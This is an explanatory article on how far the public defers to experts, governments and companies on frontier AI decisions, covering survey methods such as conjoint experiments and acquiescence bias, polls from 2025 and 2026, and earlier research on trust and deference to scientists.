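# Public deference to experts and institutions on frontier AI decisions

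## What deference is and how it is measured

When a company finishes training a new AI model, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough to release. Very few citizens can work this out for themselves, because they have not seen the test results and most could not interpret them. They can instead accept somebody else's answer. The company knows the model best but earns money by releasing it. A regulator has legal powers but usually knows less about the model. Scientists outside the company may understand the tests without the authority to act on them. Elected politicians answer to voters but seldom know much about machine learning.

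To defer is to accept another's judgement or decision because of who they are, without judging the matter oneself. Political scientists, philosophers and researchers in science communication have long studied deference on subjects such as climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. More recently, some have studied it on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build. Their findings are hard to compare, partly because "deference" covers several different attitudes and partly because people's answers depend considerably on how researchers ask the question.

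### Believing an expert and letting an expert decide

To defer can mean to accept someone's opinion out of respect for their knowledge or experience, or to let someone else decide. Howell (2019) takes both meanings from the Cambridge Dictionary in *Science & the Authoritarian*, a doctoral dissertation on American attitudes to science. Suppose a scientist reports that a model gave real help to one in fifty testers who tried to plan a cyberattack with it. A citizen who believes the figure on the scientist's word defers on facts. Letting the scientist decide whether one in fifty is low enough means deferring on a decision, which is a much larger concession.

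Experts who know the facts relevant to a decision do not necessarily know what should be decided. The philosopher Alex Worsnip points out in *Deference to Experts* that an economist may know which policies maximise GDP without having any special knowledge of whether a country ought to maximise GDP rather than, say, equality of income. Nathan Ballantyne, also a philosopher, calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts claim authority outside their own field. Such trespassing is easy to miss with AI, because a scientist who calls a model safe is both reporting a measurement and judging how much danger is acceptable.

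Deference also comes in degrees. Horwitz, writing about constitutional law in *Three Facts of Deference*, defines it as replacing one's own judgement with someone else's. Some philosophers recommend that lay people do this entirely where there are identifiable experts, on the grounds that mixing in their own assessment is more likely to add error than truth. Worsnip thinks the most forceful reply may be Jennifer Lackey's argument that such a rule would require people to believe an expert who said something obviously absurd. A milder practice is to give the expert's opinion a lot of weight but still take one's own view into account. Researchers cannot distinguish the two practices with an ordinary survey question, because people who follow either one tick "agree".

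Even someone who defers completely must first judge whom to believe. Worsnip describes a dilemma about this choice. If an expert is anyone whom society publicly treats as an authority, then experts are easy to find, but some of them will be mistaken, biased or lying. If an expert is someone with a record of being right, then deferring is sound advice, but hardly anyone can follow it because checking the record takes knowledge that lay people lack. Surveys that offer "independent experts" as an answer usually leave the term undefined, so each respondent decides who counts as one.

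### Trust, delegation and resignation

Deference is a way of dealing with a question and differs from trust, which is an attitude towards a person or institution. Trust in experts is often trust in their testimony. Baghramian and Panizza, in *Expertise and the Ethics of Trust*, describe it as trusting both what experts tell non-experts and the policies based on their advice. Philosophers disagree about whether trusting someone means predicting that they will be reliable, holding them to an obligation, or both.

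On any of these accounts, trust and deference can occur separately. A person may trust a company's engineers to report their tests honestly and still want a regulator to make the decision. Another may have little respect for the regulator but accept its decision because someone has to make one. In practice, trust and deference often occur together. Dominique Brossard, who developed the standard survey questions on the subject, said of her findings on agricultural biotechnology in New York State, "We trust scientists to the point that we defer to them" (Chaptman 2007, *Survey examines Americans' trust in science*). But Howell, Wirz and colleagues, in *Deference and decision-making in science and society*, complain that researchers often conflate the two. They use "deference to scientific authority" to mean a narrower and stronger disposition, the belief that scientists and not the public should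 make decisions on science in society.

Delegation is a formal act in which a legislature grants an agency authority by law. *Subdelegating Powers* reviews one prominent explanation of why the US Congress delegates, which is that it wants to use the agency's superior expertise. Individual citizens cannot delegate in this sense. They can only approve or disapprove of what the legislature has done, and the agency keeps its legal powers whether or not anyone defers to it.

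Resigned acceptance is the easiest of these attitudes to mistake for deference. The clearest evidence of it comes from research on online privacy. Draper and Turow's *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* describes people who want to control the information that companies hold about them but feel unable to do so. In a 2015 American survey by the Annenberg School for Communication, quoted by Nadler and McGuigan, 84% of internet users agreed that they wanted more control over what marketers could learn about them, and 65% agreed that they had come to accept having little. The feeling has persisted. In the 2023 survey *Americans Can't Consent*, 80% said they had little control over how marketers could learn about them online. Someone who saw only the 65% figure might conclude that the public was content. Similarly, a poll can fail to distinguish people who are resigned to AI companies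 approving their own models from people who think the companies ought to.

### Four decisions about frontier AI

The question "Who should decide about AI?" combines at least four decisions. The first is whether to build a system, for instance whether to start a training run that might produce a far more capable model. The second is whether to release the finished model, to whom, and with what safeguards. The third is what rules every company must follow, such as which tests to run and what to disclose. The fourth is whether companies are complying with those rules. Checking compliance is the most technical of the four, while the decision to build depends heavily on what people want from the future. A citizen could therefore consistently trust specialists to check compliance but not to decide whether a system should be built.

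In late 2026, AI companies decide what to build and make most release decisions, although the American government has begun to intervene in some. Legislatures and governments write the rules, through binding law in the European Union and largely through voluntary commitments at the federal level in the United States. The companies' own safety teams, outside evaluators who have access by agreement with the companies, and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute share the checking.

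### Three ways of asking

Most of the older evidence on deference comes from asking people whether they agree with a set of statements. Brossard's 2002 scale includes "Scientists know best what is good for the public" and a statement that scientists should do what they think best even if they have to persuade people that it is right. She also wrote items about participation, such as one saying that scientists should heed the public's wishes even when they think citizens are mistaken. Howell found that none of the four deference statements explicitly covers what society should do with the results of research, because two mention no particular decision and the other two concern how research is conducted. More deferent respondents did tend to favour a smaller role for citizens in decisions about human gene editing, but she still judged that the scale had problems of validity and reliability.

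The agree-disagree format is prone to acquiescence bias, in which some people answer "agree", "yes" or "true" more or less regardless of the statement. Someone who agreed with all of Brossard's items would appear both deferential to scientists and strongly in favor of public participation.

Researchers can detect this habit of agreeing by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. Imagine that 60% of one half agree that independent experts should decide on the release of new AI models, while 56% of the other half agree that they should *not*, so both positions seem to have majority support. The second result means that 44% rejected the negative version. If the habit inflates agreement with both versions equally, real support is 52%, midway between 60% and 44%, and the habit added eight points to each version. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes experiments of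 this design, in which acquiescence inflated estimates of belief in conspiracy theories and misinformation. It also reports a problem with online panels. Inattentive and fraudulent respondents had produced one of the patterns in the earlier data, and attention checks did not fully solve the problem.

Asking respondents to choose from a list avoids the pull towards answering "yes". For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle of the RAND Corporation asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The choices, in random order, were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, and none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. The researchers read it as having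 no opinion, but it could equally mean that respondents rejected every option. They also treat the answers as preferences about oversight, because they think the public finds it easier to consider who runs a system than how its governance is structured. That may be true, but plenty of people would trust a private firm to operate a power station and still want somebody else to inspect it.

How people choose from a list of names also affects the results. In the summer of 2018, Pew Research Center (2019) asked a random half of 4,581 American adults to tick every item that applied on a list, and the other half to answer yes or no to each item. These two formats sometimes produce very different estimates. The likely reason, given by the political science site Good Authority, is that weighing every item on a list takes discipline, and respondents without much motivation settle for an answer that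 will do. If 30% tick "a regulator" in one survey and 60% say yes to a regulator in another, the public's views might therefore be the same in both.

Neither format shows what people would give up to get the decision-maker they prefer. Researchers measure this with a conjoint experiment. Each respondent sees two proposals side by side and picks one, and a computer sets the features of each proposal at random. In an invented example, 200 people each choose once, so together they see 400 proposals and choose 200.

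| Who decides on release | Who checks compliance | Times shown | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | The company itself | 100 | 30 |
| Elected government | An outside auditor | 100 | 56 |
| Independent experts | The company itself | 100 | 42 |
| Independent experts | An outside auditor | 100 | 72 |

The marginal mean of a feature is the share of proposals with that feature that respondents chose, regardless of what else the proposals contained. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes it as the level of favourability towards the feature. When respondents choose between two proposals, a marginal mean of 50% indicates indifference. Respondents saw 200 proposals that left the decision to experts and chose 42 + 72 = 114 of them, a marginal mean of 57%. They chose 30 + 56 = 86 of the 200 proposals that left it to elected government,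 a marginal mean of 43%.

The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the change in that share when one feature changes and the rest stay as they are. With the company checking itself, a switch from government to experts raises the share from 30% to 42%, or 12 points. With an outside auditor it rises from 56% to 72%, or 16 points. The average is 14 points. Changing the checker from the company to an auditor is worth twice as much, 28 points. In the notation of *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), which credits the measure to Hainmueller and colleagues in 2014, the effect of setting feature $j$ to $\ell$ instead of a baseline $\ell_0$ is

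$$\text{AMCE}_j(\ell,\ell_0)=E\left[\bar{Y}(\ell,A_{-j})-\bar{Y}(\ell_0,A_{-j})\right]$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the probability that respondents choose a proposal and $A_{-j}$ stands for all its other features, over which the formula takes the average.

The 57% is how often expert-led proposals beat the proposals they were paired with, not the share of the public that wants experts in charge. A positive AMCE also doesn't prove that most people favor experts, because it combines how many people care with how much they care. If one respondent in five always picks the expert-led proposal (an effect of 100 points) and the other four are slightly less likely to pick a proposal when experts lead it (minus 10 points each), the average effect is still plus 12 points.

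*Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) shows that comparisons between groups can also mislead, because the result depends on the baseline. Suppose younger respondents choose 40% of company-led proposals, 50% of government-led ones and 60% of expert-led ones, while older respondents choose 30%, 60% and 60%. Measured against government, experts gain 10 points among the young and nothing among the old, so the young seem keener on experts. Measured against companies, experts gain 20 points among the young and 30 among the old, so the old seem keener. Yet both groups chose expert-led proposals equally often. The paper therefore advises researchers to compare groups by their marginal means (here, the percentages of proposals chosen).

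### Two senses of legitimacy

All three instruments can measure perceived legitimacy, which is citizens' belief that a decision or a body deserves acceptance. Normative legitimacy is whether the body has the right to decide, and only argument can settle that. Worsnip imagines a totalitarian state that has convinced all its citizens that everything it does is wise and just. A pollster there would record perceived legitimacy close to 100%, whether or not the state had the right to decide.

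People may accept a decision for different reasons, which political scientists often sort by the stage of the decision they concern. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which depends on who took part in the decision or chose those who did, from output legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the result. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between was open, competent and fair, and whether the decision-makers had to account for what they did. If a minister answerable to parliament approves a new AI model, the approval has a claim to input legitimacy. Publishing test results and hearing from critics would add throughput legitimacy. The approval's output legitimacy can't be judged on the day of release, because nobody yet knows what the model will do once millions of people use it.

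## Whom the public wants to decide about AI

Since 2025, pollsters have asked Americans several times, and people in other countries less often, some version of the question of who should make decisions about frontier AI. Independent experts come first in the American polls that offer them as an answer. In polls that offer only governments, companies and partnerships, the results are much less decisive, and many people decline to choose.

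### Polls that offer independent experts

Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models and has an interest in the answer, paid for the largest of these polls, the Anthropic Public Record. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Of these, 43% said they trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, 19% for state and local government, and 15% for AI companies. The figures add up to 117%, so respondents must have been able to name more than one institution, yet more than half did not name experts.

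Anthropic has proposed mandatory independent safety testing for frontier models, so public trust in independent experts helps its case. The 15% figure for AI companies is harder to see as self-serving. A bigger problem is that Anthropic's announcement reports these results without the exact wording of the question, which matters a lot for a term as loose as "independent experts".

The same survey suggests that people can want an institution involved without trusting it to decide. Only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, but 71% thought it should be involved in developing and regulating AI. Despite their trust in experts, people favoured other remedies over expert oversight. When they picked the three things that would best ensure AI serves humanity, 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm, 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth, and 29% chose independent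 watchdogs with real power, the option closest to giving experts authority.

In an October 2026 poll reported in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans picked the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside both government and the AI industry came first, though fewer than half (48%) chose them. A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration, came second with 33%. Part of its appeal may be that it does not exist and so has no record to criticise. AI companies and an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, got 21% each, and 17% trusted nobody on the list.

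*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. The firm Bryson Gillette ran the survey between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" AI, which would perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They were also asked who should decide whether and how to develop each. International scientific organisations came first, with national regulatory agencies a very close second, independent scientific organisations third and the companies developing the technology fourth. About half of respondents chose one of the two kinds of scientific organisation.

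The descriptions may have influenced this result. They mentioned "enormous benefits" as well as "extreme risks" from superhuman AI, but also said that many AI researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman systems could take months or even weeks. Someone who has just read that could well be less willing to let a company decide than someone thinking about a chatbot.

The companies ranked fourth overall, but their rank varied with how much people knew about AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) grouped people by how many of 16 questions about the abilities of current AI they answered correctly. The 15% with the lowest scores put the companies first for both kinds of AI, while the 24% with the highest scores put international scientific organisations first and independent ones second. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were also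 relatively open to company involvement, so tested and self-rated knowledge seem to go with different choices.

Americans already respected AI researchers before modern chatbots existed. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and reported in 2019 that the public had the most confidence in university researchers and the US military to develop AI. Few people had used anything like today's models at the time, so the results are only of historical interest.

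### Governments against companies

On 18 and 19 June 2026, less than a week after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 US adults whom they trusted more "to determine whether the model is safe" (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). The government was the choice of 30% and Anthropic of 14%, while 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Only 51% of the sample had heard of Claude, so many respondents would have been comparing the government with a company they did not know.

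When Verasight asked about such disputes in general, 49% said the government should have the final say even if AI companies disagreed, 15% said the companies should, and 35% were unsure. The government's share was 19 points higher than in the question about the particular case, while the companies' share was almost the same. Apparently, some people who felt unable to judge the particular case did have a view about who should settle cases like it, which is a fairly pure form of deference on a decision. Only 15% chose the companies even though that answer included the reason that they "understand the technology better than regulators".

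Companies can rate higher than the government when a poll asks about conduct. In Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026), a survey of 1,048 American adults on 6 May 2026, people trusted AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly, although distrust of the companies exceeded trust by 14 points. The two polls are compatible, because a person can think that a company handles its own technology better than the government would and still not want that company to decide whether its product is safe for everyone else.

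Americans are also unusually distrustful of their government on AI. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, draws on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted between 21 March and 4 April 2025. In the United States, 31% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%) were almost as low, and Britain was at 39%. The average was 54%, with India at 65%, Indonesia at 76% and Singapore at 81%.

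Yet when Pew Research Center asked Americans that same spring whether they trusted their government to regulate AI *effectively*, 44% said they did and 47% said they did not. The two polls differ by 13 points within one season, so neither number deserves much weight. The change of adverb and differences in the samples may each explain part of the gap. Pew also found that 43% of Americans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, almost as many as trusted their own government. Across 25 countries, Stanford HAI reports median trust of 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

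In these surveys, people rated each government separately, so a high score does not mean they prefer government to the alternatives. Singaporeans might trust scientists or companies just as much.

### Partnerships and "none of the above"

In RAND's spring 2025 survey of Americans, Sargent and colleagues asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 48% gave the highest rating and 78% gave six or more. There was no similar agreement on who should manage and operate such systems, and "none of the above" was the most common answer. Among those who chose a type of organisation, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a public-private one, ahead of private firms and the US government. The survey did not offer independent experts as an option.

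To find out what sort of person chose what, Sargent and colleagues fitted a multinomial logit regression. This statistical model relates each answer to several characteristics at once, and it compares every option with a single reference answer, here "none of the above":

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{option }k)}{P(\text{none of the above})}=a_k+b_kM+c_kL+d_kC+\dots$$

$M$ is the importance a person attached to monitoring AI, $L$ is the importance they attached to American leadership in AI, and $C$ is their concern about China leading instead. The remaining terms cover age group, income and sex. For the multinational partnership, the coefficient on $M$ is 0.208. Since $e^{0.208}$ is about 1.23, each extra point of importance is associated with 23% higher odds of choosing that partnership over "none of the above". If 20 people who rate monitoring at seven choose the partnership for every 30 who choose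 "none", the model predicts about 25 for every 30 among otherwise similar people who rate it at eight.

Converting the other coefficients in the same way gives these changes in the odds for each extra point.

| Option, compared with "none of the above" | Importance of monitoring AI | Concern about Chinese leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | +23% | no clear link |
| Public-private partnership | no clear link | no clear link |
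| US government | +12% | +14% |
| Private firms | −9% | +11% |
| Foreign government | −31% | no clear link |
| No oversight necessary | −27% | no clear link |

People who care more about oversight lean towards multinational bodies and away from private firms, while people who worry about China lean towards both the US government and American firms. Many Americans have both concerns, since 72% rated their concern about China at six or more and 78% did so for monitoring. The US government is the only option both groups lean towards, but it was not a popular answer.

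The regression also helps clarify what respondents meant by "none of the above". Those who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely to choose each of the six other answers over "none". That fits RAND's reading of "none" as having no opinion, since people interested in a subject tend to have opinions about it. But those who valued monitoring more were more likely to choose "none" over a private firm, which looks like a rejection. The respondents who chose "none" probably include both people with no opinion and people who rejected the options.

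Income, sex and age were also associated with people's choices. People in households earning $100,000 or more a year had nearly three times the odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none" as those in households earning under $25,000. Men had about two and a half times women's odds of choosing private firms, and Millennials had almost eight times the odds of Generation Z, the youngest adults. All of these are associations in a single survey, so they don't show that the public would answer differently if it became richer or more worried.

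### An experiment in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) had people choose between whole proposals instead of names. They ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people in each country from its online panels.

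Participants first read that proposals for regulating AI could differ in three ways. The proposals could aim to make people safer from AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms could develop the rules, and the rules could apply nationally or internationally. Participants then considered AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, in random order. For each subject, they read a short account of the hopes and worries, such as higher productivity and lost jobs, and compared three pairs of proposals. They chose the proposal they preferred in each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Each person compared nine pairs, for a total of 256,302 evaluations across all participants.

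What the rules were for mattered most. People chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals, a gap of some 12 points. The gap between governments and technology firms was only about 3 points, and so was the gap between international and national rules. For comparison, people picked whichever proposal stood first on the screen 55.8% of the time. The order of the proposals therefore made roughly four times as much difference as who would write the rules. (Random assignment keeps this habit from distorting the other estimates.)

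The results for each feature can be combined into a rough prediction of how often people would choose any proposal when paired with the others:

$$P(\text{chosen})=0.437+0.125\,S-0.029\,F+0.029\,I$$

Here $S$ is 1 for a safety proposal, $F$ is 1 if technology firms write the rules, and $I$ is 1 if the rules are international; otherwise each is 0. International safety rules written by governments would do best, at 59%, and national innovation rules written by firms would do worst, at 41%. National safety rules written by firms come out at 53% and international innovation rules written by governments at 47%, so the purpose of the rules matters more to people than who writes them. Lundgren and Tallberg also checked for interactions between the features, which adding up their separate effects would miss, and found only small ones.

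The preference for governments is fragile as well as small. Compared with the first subject people considered, it was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. The overall average was just under 3 points, which implies a preference of only about half a point in the first subject, before people had made several comparisons. The preference also varied by subject, from 4.6 points on policing and 3.4 on warfare to no clear preference on AI at work. When people rated the proposals separately, putting technology firms in charge lowered the score by less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Even the less popular options averaged above the midpoint, so most people who preferred government rules would evidently not have been outraged by company ones.

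The averages also hide large differences between countries. The figures below are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those too close to zero to rule out chance at the 5% level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22 | +5 | +3 |
| Germany | +21 | +6 | +4 |
| United States | +17 | +3 | 0* |
| South Africa | +14 | −3* | +7 |
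| Brazil | +9 | −3 | +5 |
| India | +3* | +2* | +5 |
| China | +1* | +10 | −4 |

Brazilians slightly preferred company rules to government ones, and Indians and South Africans had no statistically clear preference. The Chinese favoured government authority more strongly than anyone else and were the only ones to prefer national rules to international ones. Americans had no preference between national and international rules. Support for safety was also weakest in India and China, but both results narrowly missed statistical significance and would have reached it without survey weights. Only 5% of the Indian sample had little schooling, and correcting for this meant counting some people 17 times as much as the average respondent, which makes the Indian estimates rather imprecise.

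Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth, that people turn to private regulators where the state seems less able to govern a complex technology, and that citizens of the two leading AI powers have less reason to share control. These are plausible guesses, but the experiment did not test them.

The AI Index figures on trust in government do not match the preferences found in the experiment. Americans had the least trust in their government to regulate AI, at 31%, yet they preferred government rules to company rules. Indians, at 65%, and South Africans, at 55%, had no clear preference. This is probably because the choice depends on how people regard both governments and companies. In Lundgren and Tallberg's own data, trust in technology companies was generally higher than trust in government, especially in India and South Africa. But even people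 with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred government authority when they had to choose.

Social position made more difference than left-right ideology. People with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favoured government over companies by almost 9 points more than people with none of these advantages. Their preference for safety over innovation was weaker by about the same amount. People who answered three factual questions about AI correctly also leaned more towards government. Similarly, in the Future of Life Institute's survey, the people who knew least about AI were the ones who put companies first. Neither survey shows that learning about AI would change people's minds.

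Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the leading approaches to AI regulation do not match what citizens want, above all in the United States. They describe US policy as favouring innovation, self-regulation and national rules. The evidence for a mismatch with American opinion is strong on the purpose of regulation (17 points), thin on who should write the rules (3 points), and absent on international rules.

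Whether the public puts innovation first depends partly on how the question is worded. In a survey by Ipsos and Google that Stanford HAI reports, 58% of people worldwide thought it more important to foster advances in science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, while 41% chose protecting affected industries through regulation. More people choose innovation when it is tied to advances such as new medicines and weighed against protecting industries, but more choose safety when the question weighs people's safety against "technological innovation" in the abstract.

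### How the list of answers shapes the result

Similar differences in wording explain much of the apparent disagreement about who should decide. The surveys asked about different tasks and offered different candidates.

| Survey | The task | Experts or scientists on the list? | Leading answer | AI or technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues, March–April 2025 | Manage and operate increasingly capable AI | No | None of the above | Behind both kinds of partnership |
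| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Determine whether and how to develop advanced AI | Yes, in two categories | International scientific organisations | Fourth |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Make decisions about how AI is developed and used | Yes | Independent experts, 43% | 15% |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025 | Develop regulation | No | Governments, 51% of proposals chosen | 49% of proposals chosen |
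| Verasight, June 2026 | Determine whether a model is safe | No | Not familiar enough to say, 56% | 14% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Regulate AI | Yes | Independent experts, 48% | 21% |

RAND's results may differ from the others because its list had no option for independent experts. Respondents who favored experts could choose a partnership and hope that scientists would be part of it, or choose "none of the above". If even a modest share of the "none" group had experts in mind, RAND's survey and Anthropic's are compatible. RAND also asked about operating AI rather than regulating it, which may have added to the difference.

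Results also depend on how many answers each person can give. Suppose ten people are choosing between the government, AI companies and independent experts. Four prefer the government, four prefer the companies and two prefer the experts, but everyone who prefers the government or the companies puts experts second. If each person gives one answer, experts come last with 20%. If each gives two, the same preferences put experts first with 100%, and neither of the others can get more than 60%. Allowing several answers therefore helps options that most people find acceptable, even if few people rank them first. Navigator's and Anthropic's questions allowed several answers, so their results could be consistent with experts being many people's second choice. Wide acceptability may well matter more than enthusiasm for a body that decides on everyone's behalf, but it is a weaker form of support.

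Letting people opt out has a similar effect. Verasight's 30% for the government is lower than the 49% who would give it the final say in general, but the first question offered an easy way to decline, and most people took it. Among the rest, the government led Anthropic by 68% to 32%. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, nobody could decline, so people without an opinion had to pick something. Their more or less random choices would pull every result towards 50%, which may be one reason the preference for governments looks so slight. About 39% of the participants failed a demanding attention check, and the preferences of those who passed were, if anything, slightly stronger.

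The label "independent experts" also favors the experts, because it implies that they have no stake in the outcome and know what they are doing. Anyone who accepts that description has already accepted most of the case for putting them in charge. The competing answers don't describe anyone so favorably. "The federal government" brings to mind a particular president and Congress, and "AI companies" a few well-known billionaires. Government would surely do better if a pollster replaced "the federal government" with "competent officials with no political agenda", and "academics who study AI" might do worse than "independent experts" even though many of the same people would fit both descriptions.

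Survey results for international bodies suggest that the way an institution is described affects public support for it. International bodies ranked first when described as "international scientific organizations" and did well in RAND's list as a "multinational partnership". Only about a fifth of respondents favoured them when they were described as "international bodies" or as an organisation that the United Nations might run. The surveys also differed in format and in the tasks they asked about, so wording can't explain the whole difference, but a word such as "scientific" or "partnership" probably helps.

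Despite these caveats, support for experts appeared in three surveys with different sponsors and questions, and AI companies were far behind in each. But no respondent was choosing an actual organisation with a budget, a director and a record of mistakes. The percentages are therefore better evidence that people want decision-makers who are knowledgeable and have no stake in the outcome than that they support any existing body.

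## Trust in place of knowledge

Hardly anyone who tells a pollster that independent experts should decide about AI could check those experts' work. People are in the same position with nuclear power, pesticides and vaccines, yet they still form opinions about how dangerous these are. According to researchers on risk perception, people who cannot assess a hazard assess whoever is in charge of it, and if the managers seem competent and honest, they conclude that the risk is probably small. Trust is a shortcut, because forming an opinion of a company or an agency is much easier than learning how a reactor can fail.

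### Familiar and unfamiliar hazards

If trust makes up for missing knowledge, it should matter less to people who have the knowledge. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, tested this prediction by asking 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, their trust in the authorities managing each one, and their own knowledge of it. Trust correlated strongly with judgements of risk and benefit where participants knew little, but not significantly where they knew a lot.

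Trust may also explain an odd pattern in how people think about hazards. Those who see a large risk in something usually see little benefit in it, although plenty of dangerous things, such as surgery, are very useful. This negative correlation became weaker when Siegrist and Cvetkovich held trust constant. The usual way to do that is to calculate a partial correlation:

$$r_{RB\cdot T}=\frac{r_{RB}-r_{RT}\,r_{BT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{RT}^2)(1-r_{BT}^2)}}$$

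Here $R$ is perceived risk, $B$ is perceived benefit and $T$ is trust. Suppose, with invented figures, that risk and benefit correlate at −0.5, trust and risk at −0.6, and trust and benefit at 0.6. The partial correlation between risk and benefit, controlling for trust, is then (−0.5 + 0.36)/0.64, or about −0.22. Differences in how much people trust the authorities would account for more than half of the apparent opposition between risk and benefit.

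*Perception of Hazards* sampled only 91 people, all students at one American university. In a sample that size, a correlation weaker than about 0.2 is not statistically significant, so trust could still have modestly influenced how they judged familiar hazards. Familiar hazards may also differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways, such as how much control people have over their exposure. In a later review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2019) acknowledged that the importance of trust was often disputed and argued that the form of trust people rely on also matters. Someone may, for instance, trust an AI company's engineers to understand their model without trusting its executives to delay a profitable release.

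### A lasting belief about scientists

Trust in the managers of a hazard depends on who they are and what they have done recently. Brossard and a fellow communication researcher, Matthew Nisbet, proposed that some Americans also have a more general and lasting belief that scientists should decide scientific matters. Their paper, *Deference to Scientific Authority among a Low Information Public* (2007), used a mail survey in New York State about agricultural biotechnology, the field that produced genetically modified crops.

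In Brossard and Nisbet's model, schools and the wider culture teach people that science is an exceptional form of knowledge, free of political and personal bias. Some people conclude that scientists should therefore be left alone to make the decisions. These people tend to trust the scientists who work on a new technology and, partly for that reason, to support the technology. Lee and Scheufele's *The Influence of Knowledge and Deference Toward Scientific Authority* (2006) summarises findings that such deference predicted attitudes to agricultural biotechnology both directly and through trust in scientists, largely regardless of how much people knew about the subject.

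The survey questions came from Brossard's 2002 scale. The scale has two general statements about scientists knowing and doing what is best, and two about research. The research statements are that scientists should decide what type of research to do on the issue in question, and that they should get research done even if it displeases people. Howell notes that most later researchers kept only the two general statements. Brossard also found that more educated people were more likely to want scientific decisions left to scientists. This supports the idea that schools encourage deference, because education usually goes with less authoritarian attitudes.

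### Nanotechnology, which almost nobody understood

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, let researchers study opinion among people who knew almost nothing about the subject. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (Besley, 2010) reports that in American surveys conducted each year from 2006 to 2009, between 37% and 49% of respondents had heard nothing about it. People who had an opinion nevertheless expected more good than harm.

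Lee and Scheufele surveyed 706 Americans by telephone in the autumn of 2004. They measured support for nanotechnology by asking how much people agreed with using it and with funding it from the federal budget. They measured deference with three of Brossard's statements and knowledge with six true-or-false questions. The right-hand column below shows how strongly each factor predicted support after they controlled for the other factors and for age, sex and income.

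| Factor | Simple correlation with support | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to scientific authority | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Following science on television | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Following science in newspapers | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Following science on the web | 0.28 | no clear link |
| Knowledge of nanotechnology | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Education | 0.19 | no clear link |

A standardised coefficient is the change in support, in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in the factor. For deference, a person who scores about 6 points higher (on a scale from 3 to 30) would score about 1.6 points higher on support (on a scale from 2 to 20). For knowledge, a person who gets one and a half more answers right out of six would score about 0.4 points higher on support.

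The quiz was a rather poor measure, which probably made knowledge look less important than it was. Respondents averaged 3.9 right answers, while guessing would produce three. But correcting the simple correlations for measurement error, using Lee and Scheufele's reliability figures, raises the correlation for knowledge to only about 0.31 and that for deference to about 0.56. Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, may be another source of the gap. People prone to it would score high on both deference and support, but it would not have helped them in the quiz, which included false statements.

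Lee and Scheufele also looked at where deference might come from. People who followed science on television were more deferent but no more knowledgeable. Those who followed it in newspapers or on the web did know more, but their deference was no higher. Science programmes often present scientists as important authority figures, which could make viewers more deferent, but Lee and Scheufele accept that deferent people may also choose to watch such programmes. Media use, education, age, sex and income together explained only 6% of the variation in deference.

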